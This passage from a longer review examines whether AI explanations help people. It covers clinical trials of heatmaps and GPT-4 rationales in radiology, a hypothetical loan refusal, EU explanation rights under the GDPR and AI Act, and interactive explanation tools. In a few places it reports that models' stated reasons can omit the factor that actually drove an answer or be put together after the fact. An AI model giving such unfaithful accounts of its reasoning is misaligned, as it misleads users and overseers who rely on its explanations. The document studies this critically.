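Two other studies tested this more directly. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from deliberately biased models. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate this effect. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi et al., 2023) covers 2,760 decisions about mammograms by 92 radiologists. Heatmaps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, with or without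 numerical details about the image.

A senior radiologist, not a model, drew the heatmaps in that experiment over the area most likely to look diseased. They were therefore highly plausible, but they could not show anything about how a model had gone wrong. The software hid them until a reader clicked a button.

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the experiment. Each of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI. Some advice came with a local explanation, a box around the suspicious area, and some with a global explanation, similar images from earlier cases. The table gives the physicians' diagnostic accuracy.

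| AI advice | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Compared with the similar images, the boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, these figures imply an overall accuracy of 79.0% with boxes and 73.5% with similar images. By the same calculation, boxes give higher overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have good reason to choose the boxes.

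But the physicians got only about a quarter of the cases right when the advice was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. They also accepted or rejected advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was correct. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether advice with a box misleads people more than the same advice with no explanation.

### When a wrong answer has a good explanation

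*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included that comparison. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, the advice with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, and with both. The order of the conditions was random. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants had to say whether the finding was present.

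Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct. Kayser and colleagues used these ratings to distinguish good explanations of wrong answers from bad ones, though the ratings did not measure faithfulness. In one case, the model wrongly suggested atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), and the poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the explanations were good enough to persuade participants to agree.

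Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw no explanation, only written explanations, only heatmaps, or both. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the written explanation for wrong advice was among the more medically correct, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice than with no explanation.

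The effect of a map depended on whether its quality matched the correctness of the advice. Good maps for wrong answers and poor maps for right answers lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. When quality and correctness matched, people who saw both a map and a text were more accurate than those who saw only the map (by 4.5 points) or only the text (by 7.1 points). Several of these differences are only modestly significant, and the main analysis doesn't correct for multiple comparisons.

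Participants' opinions poorly reflected these effects. They ranked written explanations first and maps last, slightly below no explanation. They also believed that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both used the same classifier. Their doubts may have protected them by giving them more reason to check the model's answers.

### A mammography study in which heatmaps helped

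The best result for heatmaps comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*).

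The study measured two kinds of error. Automation bias meant that a radiologist saw a recommendation that had been changed to be wrong before deciding, and followed it. Anchoring bias meant that a radiologist first made a correct decision, then changed it to match the wrong recommendation.

| Error | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
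| Anchoring bias | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The fall in automation bias was large and appeared at every level of experience. It was largest for the two least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%. Unlike many of the studies in the review, this one measured what doctors did when the AI was wrong and compared AI with and without a heatmap, so it deserves more weight than a survey of whether radiologists like heatmaps.

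It is hard to credit the maps with the whole improvement. The 180 decisions in each cell came from only six people, who made 30 each, so one or two unusual readers could have changed the result considerably. The effect was also smaller after adjusting for other factors. For automation bias, the raw counts imply that heatmaps cut the odds of an error to 0.38 times their earlier level, while the adjusted estimate was 0.56.

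The fixed order is a bigger problem. Before seeing any heatmaps, the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice, once without AI and once with plain recommendations. A month may be long enough to forget most of the images, but a radiologist who noticed odd recommendations in the second session could still have been more suspicious in the third. Remembering images or being more suspicious would reduce errors in the third session even if the heatmaps were useless. Showing half the radiologists the heatmaps before the plain recommendations would have revealed whether the order mattered.

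The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones. When a model misjudges a mammogram, its heatmap comes from the same misjudgement, but the researchers changed the recommendations after the model had produced them. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a radiologist might have seen a strong highlight on a suspicious mass next to a recommendation that understated the risk, and that contradiction could have exposed the error. But a heatmap mainly shows where the model responded, not how suspicious it found the area, so it may not reveal a change of a single category. If the heatmaps didn't reveal the changes, the order of the sessions becomes a more likely cause of the improvement.

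AuntMinnieEurope also reports that accuracy on the unchanged cases rose from 86.2% without help to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. As with the neurosurgeons, this comparison does not separate the value of the heatmaps from that of the AI. Half the mammograms showed cancer, and that share and the error rate were both far higher than in ordinary screening. The researchers present the study as a demonstration that such biases exist and can change, not as an estimate of how common they are in practice.

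### Written reasoning for radiologists

Language models can give doctors written reasons for a diagnosis as well as highlights. In a 2026 trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, each in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

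| Format | Correct advice from GPT-4 | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the step-by-step argument produced a statistically significant gain. Clinicians who saw it also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. This second comparison is the fairer measure of what the explanation added.

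But GPT-4 didn't give the same diagnoses in every format. In one case, a woman's eye tumour had spread to other organs. The step-by-step argument correctly identified it as a melanoma that had started in the eye, while the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first. Over the 20 cases, the step-by-step version was right in one more case than the plain diagnosis and in three more than the first item on the list. Each case counts for five points of accuracy, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point difference if radiologists tended to follow it.

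Text length may also have influenced the results. The step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words and the plain diagnoses 63. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for text length, decision time and the length of the radiologists' answers, the step-by-step format's advantage over the plain diagnosis shrank to 2.5 points. This adjustment may be too strict, because a good argument could work by getting a radiologist to spend longer on a case.

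The trial still provides some of the better evidence for written explanations. The advice included GPT-4's real mistakes, the participants were radiologists, and they had to name a diagnosis instead of choosing one from a list. Earlier trials of GPT-4 were less favourable. *AI Consilium* cites one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

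The result could also hold even if the text didn't describe how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis. The argument about the eye tumour listed facts that a radiologist could check against the case, such as the masses in the liver and the patient's years of blindness in that eye. An unfaithful account can still remind a doctor of relevant evidence, but it is a poor basis for judging whether the model works soundly.

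### Explanations in an emergency department

Experiments with test cases may exaggerate how much doctors respond to AI. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2020 deployment in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while diagnosing COVID-19 pneumonia from chest X-rays. According to the review, the physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate.

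A result like this could mean that the physicians ignored the system, or that they usually agreed with it already. They received the predictions and the maps together, so the result reflects the predictions as much as the maps. In either case, a map that changes no decisions can't improve accuracy or cause mistakes. Only four of the 51 studies in the review took place in clinical practice or close to it. Another of those four, on grading narrowed neck arteries by ultrasound, found a significant improvement in diagnosis at three centres. That would support the explanations only if the doctors in the comparison group had the same AI without them.

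### What could reconcile the results

Ud Din and colleagues think the type of explanation matters most. They argue that similar cases and opposing arguments make doctors weigh alternatives, while a heatmap lets them look passively. Studies of prostate MRI give this some support. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In another, seven radiologists scored images more accurately when they used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts.

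These studies were small and differed in design, and the results from Prinster and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their physicians did worse when shown similar cases than when shown boxes if the advice was right, and only slightly better if it was wrong. The review's strongest evidence for example-based explanations comes from the 118 people without medical expertise. The type of explanation may well matter, but it probably isn't the main reason the results differ.

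Another possibility is that a highlight helps only if it looks different when the model is wrong. The experiments varied a good deal in this respect.

| Study | Source of the highlight | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Drawn by a senior radiologist | No reduction in overreliance |
| Prinster and colleagues | Boxes from a simulated AI | 23.6% accuracy, against 26.1% with similar cases |
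| Kayser and colleagues | Grad-CAM maps of a real model's errors | Better accuracy with poor maps than with good ones |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Grad-CAM maps beside altered recommendations | About half as many errors as without maps |

An expert's drawing looks sensible whether or not the advice is right, so it gives a doctor no reason to doubt a wrong suggestion. A real model's map sometimes highlights the wrong area when the model makes a mistake. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information than explanations of right advice. According to Jin and colleagues' formula, explanations need this difference to help a doctor and an AI together outperform either alone. The difference also explains why maps did harm when a wrong answer happened to come with a good map. If Pesapane and colleagues' altered recommendations contradicted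 their maps, the radiologists in that study had an unusually clear warning.

Doctors also have to look at the map and think about it. The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment had to click to see one. In an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Doctors have less time for this in an emergency department than in a research reading session. A map's effect may therefore depend as much on the workflow as on what the map shows.

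To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to show doctors the same model's predictions with and without maps, in random order, and include cases the model got wrong, along with the maps it produced for them. Kayser and colleagues came closest to this design, but none of their target participants were specialist radiologists, and each person read only 20 X-rays with a map alone.

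## Why users seldom get to test an explanation

The researchers in these experiments could change an image, rerun the model and compare its answers with a known diagnosis. People who receive an explanation in everyday life can rarely do any of this. To test whether a model reasons as they do, they would need:

- a stated claim about the model that could turn out to be false
- a way to change the input and run the model again
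- a standard to compare the results with
- enough time
- someone with a duty to respond

### One loan refusal

Suppose a bank's model refuses Elena a loan. The bank gives three reasons in order of importance: her debt relative to her income, her short time at her address, and her recent applications for credit. Elena thinks a loan officer would have had the same concerns, so she assumes the model assessed her case much as an officer would.

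The list contains almost nothing she could prove false. "Debt" could come first whether the model would have approved her with €2,000 less debt or would have refused her even with no debt. She could test a claim such as "With €2,000 less debt and no other change, we would have approved the loan."

Elena also can't enter different figures, because the form requires true ones. She could apply again later, but that would add to her recent applications, which already count against her. If she pays off some debt first, two inputs will have changed. The bank may also have retrained the model by then, and in the credit example from Caraker and colleagues, retraining alone could change the top reason.

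Elena can judge the explanation only against her own idea of what a loan officer would do. Even if she could query the model, predicting its decisions correctly might prove little. If the bank refuses 80% of applicants, someone who always predicts a refusal is right 80% of the time. Elena would need cases in which an officer's decision would differ from a cruder rule's. For example, an officer might overlook a recent move if Elena had moved for a better-paid job, but a model that only counts years at an address would still count it against her.

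Such tests take time, and Elena may need the money within a week. If each of the three factors can keep its present value or take a better one, there are 2³ = 8 combinations to try, and with ten factors there are 1,024. Few users are likely to run even eight tests, since people in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues often spent less than five seconds on a suggestion and its explanation.

Finally, the employee who answers Elena's call may know no more than the list. A real Austrian case shows how long a proper answer can take. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken data protection law by not giving the customer meaningful information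 about the logic involved. The customer had to go to court again to enforce that decision, and the second court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

Some systems, such as chatbots, are easier to test because anyone can reword a question and ask it again. But a chatbot's answers can vary even when the question stays the same, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. The user also still has no standard for judging the result and no one who has to respond to it.

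### Which question the map answers

Users usually can't tell from a saliency map or ranked list which question it answers, which makes it hard to test even with full access to the model. Elisha and colleagues classify these questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame can be pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Granularity separates a fine class such as "husky" from a coarse group such as "dog". A question can combine the two, as in "Why husky and not other dogs?"

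To see how much the question matters, suppose a simple model adds up points for three features of a photograph. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Husky | Shih-tzu | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Muzzle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue eyes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For "Why husky?", the fur matters most, with 3 of the 6 points. For "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", the fur and muzzle cancel out and only the blue eyes remain. For "Why dog and not cat?", the average of the two breeds minus the cat's points gives 0 for fur, 2 for the muzzle and −0.5 for the eyes. Three faithful maps of the same model and photograph would therefore each be brightest in a different place. A user who tells huskies from shih-tzus by their eyes might see the "Why husky?" map and wrongly conclude that the model uses a different feature.

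Elena's list is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't show whom the bank compared her with. Suppose the model awards points and approves anyone with at least 50.

| | Elena | Average applicant | Applicant who just qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Time at address | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| Recent applications | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Everything else | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 46 | 66 | 50 |

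Compared with the average applicant, Elena loses 12 points for debt, 6 for her address and 3 for recent applications, which is the order on her list. Compared with someone who just qualifies, she loses 5 points for her address, 2 for debt and 1 for recent applications, so her address should come first. The second comparison is closer to what a refused applicant usually wants to know.

Elisha and colleagues argue that most tests of faithfulness cover only pointwise questions about a single class, and they propose four scores for other questions. Each score blacks out the most salient pixels in steps of 10%, up to 90% of the image, and records how the model's probabilities change. For "Why sports car and not other cars?", the value at each step is

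$$g(\alpha) = \frac{\bigl[p_s(0) - p_s(\alpha)\bigr] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[p_i(\alpha) - p_i(0)\bigr]}{2}$$

Here $p_s(\alpha)$ is the model's probability for "sports car" with a share $\alpha$ of the pixels blacked out, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are its probabilities for the $n$ other kinds of car. The final score is the area under the curve of $g$ across all steps. A map scores well if blacking out the pixels it highlights lowers the probability of "sports car" and raises the probabilities of other kinds of car.

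Elisha and colleagues tested ten saliency methods on four networks and three datasets. With one standard network and dataset, Grad-CAM scored 42.6 on questions such as "Why car?" and 4.5 on questions such as "Why sports car and not other cars?" They conclude that groups of classes are easier to explain than single classes. The difference between the two scores is weak evidence for this because they were calculated with different formulas.

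### What researchers measure and what users see

Developers who choose both the method and the measure can easily favour their own work by accident, and the same study illustrates this risk. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the study's four authors had helped to develop, came first on all four new scores but only third on an older score for contrastive explanations. Elisha and colleagues interpret the lower ranking as a sign that the older score may be flawed. They give technical reasons and may be right, but the main experiments had no users who could have provided an independent check. This omission is surprising because the paper starts from the questions users want to ask.

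One reason such checks are uncommon, according to Elisha and colleagues, is that user studies are expensive and often apply to only one task. Reviews by Müller and by Ud Din and colleagues show that many user studies exist, but few of the clinical ones tested whether explanations protect doctors from wrong predictions. Mathematical scores are a poor substitute for user studies, since they failed to identify the most helpful method in an experiment by Kares and colleagues.

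Most users also receive a static explanation, which they can't question or change. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, observe that charts, highlights and summary panels are still the most common form, even in research that puts users' needs first. Evaluations usually show people an explanation once and measure their response. This is an expert assessment rather than a count of studies, and they acknowledge that the number of conversational systems is growing.

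They describe three scenarios based on earlier research. In one, a student gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same explanation each time. The explanation is correct, but it doesn't address the student's mistake, which is misreading which term to isolate first. A static saliency map has the same limitation because it doesn't change in response to a reader's misunderstanding.

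Conversation alone doesn't make an explanation testable, though. In another scenario, a travel assistant recommends a destination. When the traveller asks why, it replies that they had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. The traveller is satisfied but can't tell whether those facts influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. To find out, the traveller would have to repeat the request without mentioning the child and see whether the recommendation changed.

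### What the law lets people ask for

Elena's rights depend on where she lives. In the European Union, she could use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, and eventually the AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Provision | When it applies | What a person can ask for | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Automated decisions under Article 22 | Meaningful information about the logic involved | In force |
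| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions by automated means alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | A human review, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the decision, if the company relies on a contract or consent | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, have similar effects and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No practical effect before 2 December 2027 |

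None of these provisions gives Elena a right to change her data and rerun the model. The GDPR comes closest. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over only the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

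An explanation of that kind would give Elena a claim she could test, which her list does not. For example, the bank might tell her that four more points for lower debt would have been enough. But the Court presented this only as a possibility, and the bank would choose which change to describe. To check the claim, Elena would still have to pay off debt and apply again.

Article 22 also requires someone to respond to her if the decision was fully automated. It may not apply if a bank employee actually makes the decision and uses the model's score as one piece of evidence.

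Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person is involved in the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does.

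The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the main rules for systems like the bank's from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the general start date of 2 August 2026 still covers that article. But the postponed rules include the one that defines which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the original proposal, explains that until this definition applies, no system counts as high-risk and Article 86 has no practical effect. The final law postponed the same rules, so this reasoning still holds.

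Some people may have to wait much longer. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. On a plain reading, a private bank that keeps its old credit model unchanged might never owe Elena an explanation under Article 86, though she could still use the GDPR.

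The GDPR may change too. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on a separate set of amendments to data protection law. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current Articles 15 and 22 remain in force. The outcome matters for work as well as credit. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. In November, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reported on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which argues that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

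BEUC wants official guidelines that link explanations to complaints. A person would ask for an explanation under Article 86 and, if it suggested a breach of the AI Act, complain to the authority that supervises such systems. An organisation that refused to explain would have to give reasons within a short, fixed period. BEUC warns that without guidelines, the right to an explanation could become a pure formality. Even under BEUC's proposal, Elena would receive an explanation of the decision and a way to complain, but not access to the model.

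### The case for restricting access

Cost gives banks and other organisations one reason not to let everyone query their models. To let Elena test her refusal, the bank would have to keep the version of the model that produced it, along with the data used, and run a secure system for queries. The EU gave rising implementation costs as one reason for postponing its high-risk rules, alongside delays to technical standards and national authorities. Those costs were for the rules as a whole, so they are weak evidence of what a query tool would cost.

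Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because repeated queries can reveal a model. If the bank's model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, anyone who can enter any values and see the exact scores can recover the weights. With four inputs, this takes five queries, one for a starting point and one for a change to each input. More complex models take more queries, and so do tools that answer only "approved" or "refused". A bank could therefore let Elena make a few yes-or-no queries at much less risk than if it gave her unlimited access to scores.

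In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the EU rejected a general exemption for trade secrets. A company that wants to protect information must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person can see.

Access could also help people game a model. If Elena learned that recent credit applications lower her score, she could borrow from a relative until the bank approved the loan, which would raise her score without improving her ability to repay. Paying off debt would raise her score but also make her a safer borrower. The risk of gaming therefore depends on what the model uses. It is greatest for accidental associations such as "Monday" in the four-word review, which anyone could add to make a review look more positive. Keeping these associations secret would also hide a fault that the developer ought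 to fix. But some useful evidence is easy to manipulate too, especially in fraud detection, so gaming is sometimes a good reason to limit what people can learn.

More information can also overwhelm people. In the third scenario from Mathur and Desai, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app why it raised a concern. The app replies with how often she reported fatigue, her average blood pressure and a score of 61% for taking her medication. She reads the answer twice, puts down her phone and doesn't mention it to her doctor. The scenario is fictional, but many people would probably react the same way to eight versions of a loan application.

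Cost, secrecy and overload are weaker objections if a specialist does the testing. The AI Act already partly provides for this. Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a high-risk system and, if those are not enough, ask for a technical test of the system. Such a test could compare thousands of applications and would not require Elena to understand the model. But the authority would decide whether to ask for one, and this power, too, will have little effect on credit models until the high-risk rules apply.

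## What happens when users can question the model

Elena has no legal right to rerun the bank's model, but researchers have built tools that would let her question a model. Some let people edit the input or choose which parts of a photograph the model uses. Others let people correct the model's reasons or ask questions about the model in ordinary language.

### Editing the input

Editing is the most direct of these methods because it shows the model's own output and doesn't depend on a saliency method. If a user deletes everything in the four-word review except "Monday", the model still classifies it as positive. But the user has to think of trying this. Deleting "great" lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.982 to 0.881, and deleting "thanks" lowers it to 0.971. Both results are consistent with a model that classifies reviews the way the user does.

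Photographs are harder to edit convincingly. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) used a network that generates realistic faces. The network reconstructs a photograph from a list of numbers, and the user changes features such as makeup or skin tone by blending in numbers from other faces. A classifier then scores each new face for smiling. Heatmaps pointed mainly to the mouth, where a person would look. But in one photograph that was borderline for the classifier, darker skin and hair produced a confident "not smiling", and moderate makeup produced a confident "smiling", with almost no change in expression. In two other photographs, closing an open mouth barely lowered the classifier's confidence.

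The heatmaps may still have been faithful, because a heatmap shows only location and there is skin around the mouth too. The edits were also imperfect. The darker-skinned face had slightly larger eyes, so skin colour may not explain the whole change. In other photographs, skin tone made no difference or makeup had the opposite effect. Kirchler and colleagues present these as case studies and did not test whether users would find such faults themselves.

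Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested letting people edit a model's input in three tasks, each with 1,296 participants in six groups. In the first task, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, and in the second, whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. Both tasks gave them seven facts about the defendant, such as age and criminal record. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Some participants saw the model's prediction with the important features highlighted. Others could also change the defendant's details, or delete words from the biography, and see the new prediction.

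Compared with static highlights, editing did not make people more accurate or less likely to accept wrong predictions in any of the tasks. In the two tasks about defendants, people who could edit were still more likely to call the model's help useful. They were also more likely to list age in one task, and race and sex in the other, among the main factors in their own decisions. Race was one of the three features most closely correlated with reoffending in that second dataset, so listing it was not simply a misreading of the data, but Liu and colleagues worry that interaction may reinforce existing biases.

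Editing may have failed to help partly because the model was linear. Changing a feature from one value to another always moved the model's score by the same amount, and the interface already listed the weights. People could learn little more from editing, apart from how close a case was to the dividing line. They might discover more with a model whose features interact, but they might also need guidance on how to use the controls. In a pilot study with 15 people, some hardly touched the controls and others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

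In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) watched 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning try 12 mock-up explanations for a bird classifier. Three of these came with six menus for changing parts of the bird in the photograph, such as turning a red wing blue, and both the prediction and the explanation could change in response. Each menu had two options, which made 64 possible birds. Half the participants found the editing overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one part at a time and changed it back before trying another.

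The edits cleared up some confusion. Sixteen people had trouble with a static chart of the bird's features, and six used the edits to work out what it meant. Twenty found the edits useful for understanding the model in general, although participants' ratings of their understanding did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the study can't show whether anyone came to understand a real model correctly. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep editing until an explanation matches what they already believe.

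Interaction can also raise users' trust in an inaccurate model. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people judge loan applications using two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. On a five-point scale, average trust was 4.22 among people who could query the models and 2.98 among those who saw no explanation. Sunny writes that participants accepted even the poor model more readily if they could understand or challenge its reasoning, but gives no figures. The evidence is weak because each participant saw only one of four kinds of explanation, leaving about four people per group.

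### Redirecting the model's attention

Users can also question an image classifier by choosing which parts of an image it uses. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, adapted a bird classifier called CHM-Corr to allow this. CHM-Corr divides a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and compares the patches with those of the 50 most similar training photographs. In the interactive version, CHM-Corr++, the user picks which patches count, and the classifier makes a new prediction.

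In one example, the classifier used only patches from a bird's body and labelled the bird a summer tanager. When the user added the beak, the classifier correctly answered "cardinal". This shows the user that the beak can change the answer, but not whether its colour or shape was decisive. The second answer also shows only what the classifier does when it uses the patches a person would, which may differ from how it classifies unaided.

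Eighteen people with expertise in machine learning made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original answer, which was wrong about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Classifier's original answer | Static explanation | User could redirect the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

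The overall difference was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could have missed a real gain or loss of several points. People who could redirect the classifier apparently took a stable answer as a sign of a correct one. When the classifier kept its original answer, they accepted it 90.8% of the time if it was right and 47.5% if it was wrong. When the answer changed, they accepted the original 75.2% of the time if it was right and 38% or less if it was wrong. Relying on stability is sensible, but a classifier that confuses two species may give the same wrong answer whichever patches it uses.

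Nguyen and colleagues suggest that there was little to correct in this task because most of the birds were clearly visible in the middle of the photograph. They expect redirection to help more in crowded scenes, where a classifier is more likely to focus on the wrong area.

### Correcting the model's reasons

A user who finds "Monday" among a model's reasons may want to remove it. In explanatory debugging, the user sees the model's reasons, corrects them, and sees how its predictions change. Setting the weight of "Monday" to zero would change the score of every review that mentions the word. Kulesza and colleagues built such a tool, EluciDebug, and found, according to Nguyen and colleagues, that interactivity improved people's understanding of the system and their ability to correct its mistakes. This is one of the more encouraging results, but the tool doesn't work with image classifiers.

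Users can correct a model most easily when its explanation shows the weights it uses. With a deep network, they can correct only what the explanation shows. If a rationale listed "great" and "thanks" but left out "Monday", users wouldn't know to correct the model's reliance on "Monday". Users may also reject good evidence that they wouldn't have used themselves, such as the surface of the clay tennis court. Gao and colleagues' experiment with human masks showed that training a model on people's corrections can improve its saliency maps much more than its answers.

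*Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that would let users dispute an assumption instead of a word or a region. Rather than giving a thumbs-down, a user would mark the faulty part of the reasoning, such as a wrong assumption, an unreliable source or an inference that doesn't follow. The framework borrows eight elements of reasoning from a guide to critical thinking: purpose, question, information, concepts, assumptions, inferences, implications and point of view. The elements a tool should display would depend on the user's role. Someone investigating a specific question would mostly check the evidence and inferences, while someone judging whether to approve a system would look at its assumptions and consequences.

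With such a tool, Elena could object that the bank's model treats a recent move as a sign of unstable finances, although she moved for a better-paid job. But the framework is only a proposal, with no working system or user trial. It would also work only if the stated reasons were the ones that produced the answer. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, models usually left out the reason that had removed Einstein from a list. A model like that could revise its explanation in response to Elena's objection and still refuse her because of the move. To find out, she would need to see its decision when only the length of time at her address is changed.

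### Asking in conversation

A chatbot can spare users from learning how to run such tests. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents one for models that work on tables of data. A language model translates the user's question into a short program, and the system then runs the program on the model being explained and puts the result into a prewritten sentence. TalkToModel can therefore mistranslate a question, but it doesn't make up the answer, as might happen in a free-text rationale.

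For example, a user can ask what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and how the predictions would change if their body mass index rose by 10. The share predicted to have diabetes increases from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user can also ask where the model tends to go wrong. One reply described a group of 53 patients for whom the model was wrong 62.3% of the time. This is probably more useful for deciding when to trust the model than a list of important features.

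If the user asks which features matter, TalkToModel computes several LIME and SHAP explanations and picks the most faithful by its own test. It adds random noise $\epsilon_n$ to the features that an explanation ranks highest, which $m$ marks with ones, and measures how much the output $f$ changes on average:

$$\mathrm{Fudge}(f,x,m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|$$

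It does this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half the features, and adds up the results. This saves users a choice that most couldn't make well. But different methods can answer different questions, as in the example of the fever and the cough, and a user who leaves the choice to the software may not realise which question it has answered.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard. Forty-five healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, tried to answer five questions with each. With TalkToModel, they answered 86.2% of the questions, and 91.8% of those answers were right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7%, and 66.1% of those were right. However, the questions were about facts that both tools could supply, such as whether glucose mattered more than age in the model's prediction for a particular patient. The study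 did not test whether people could tell a good prediction from a bad one.

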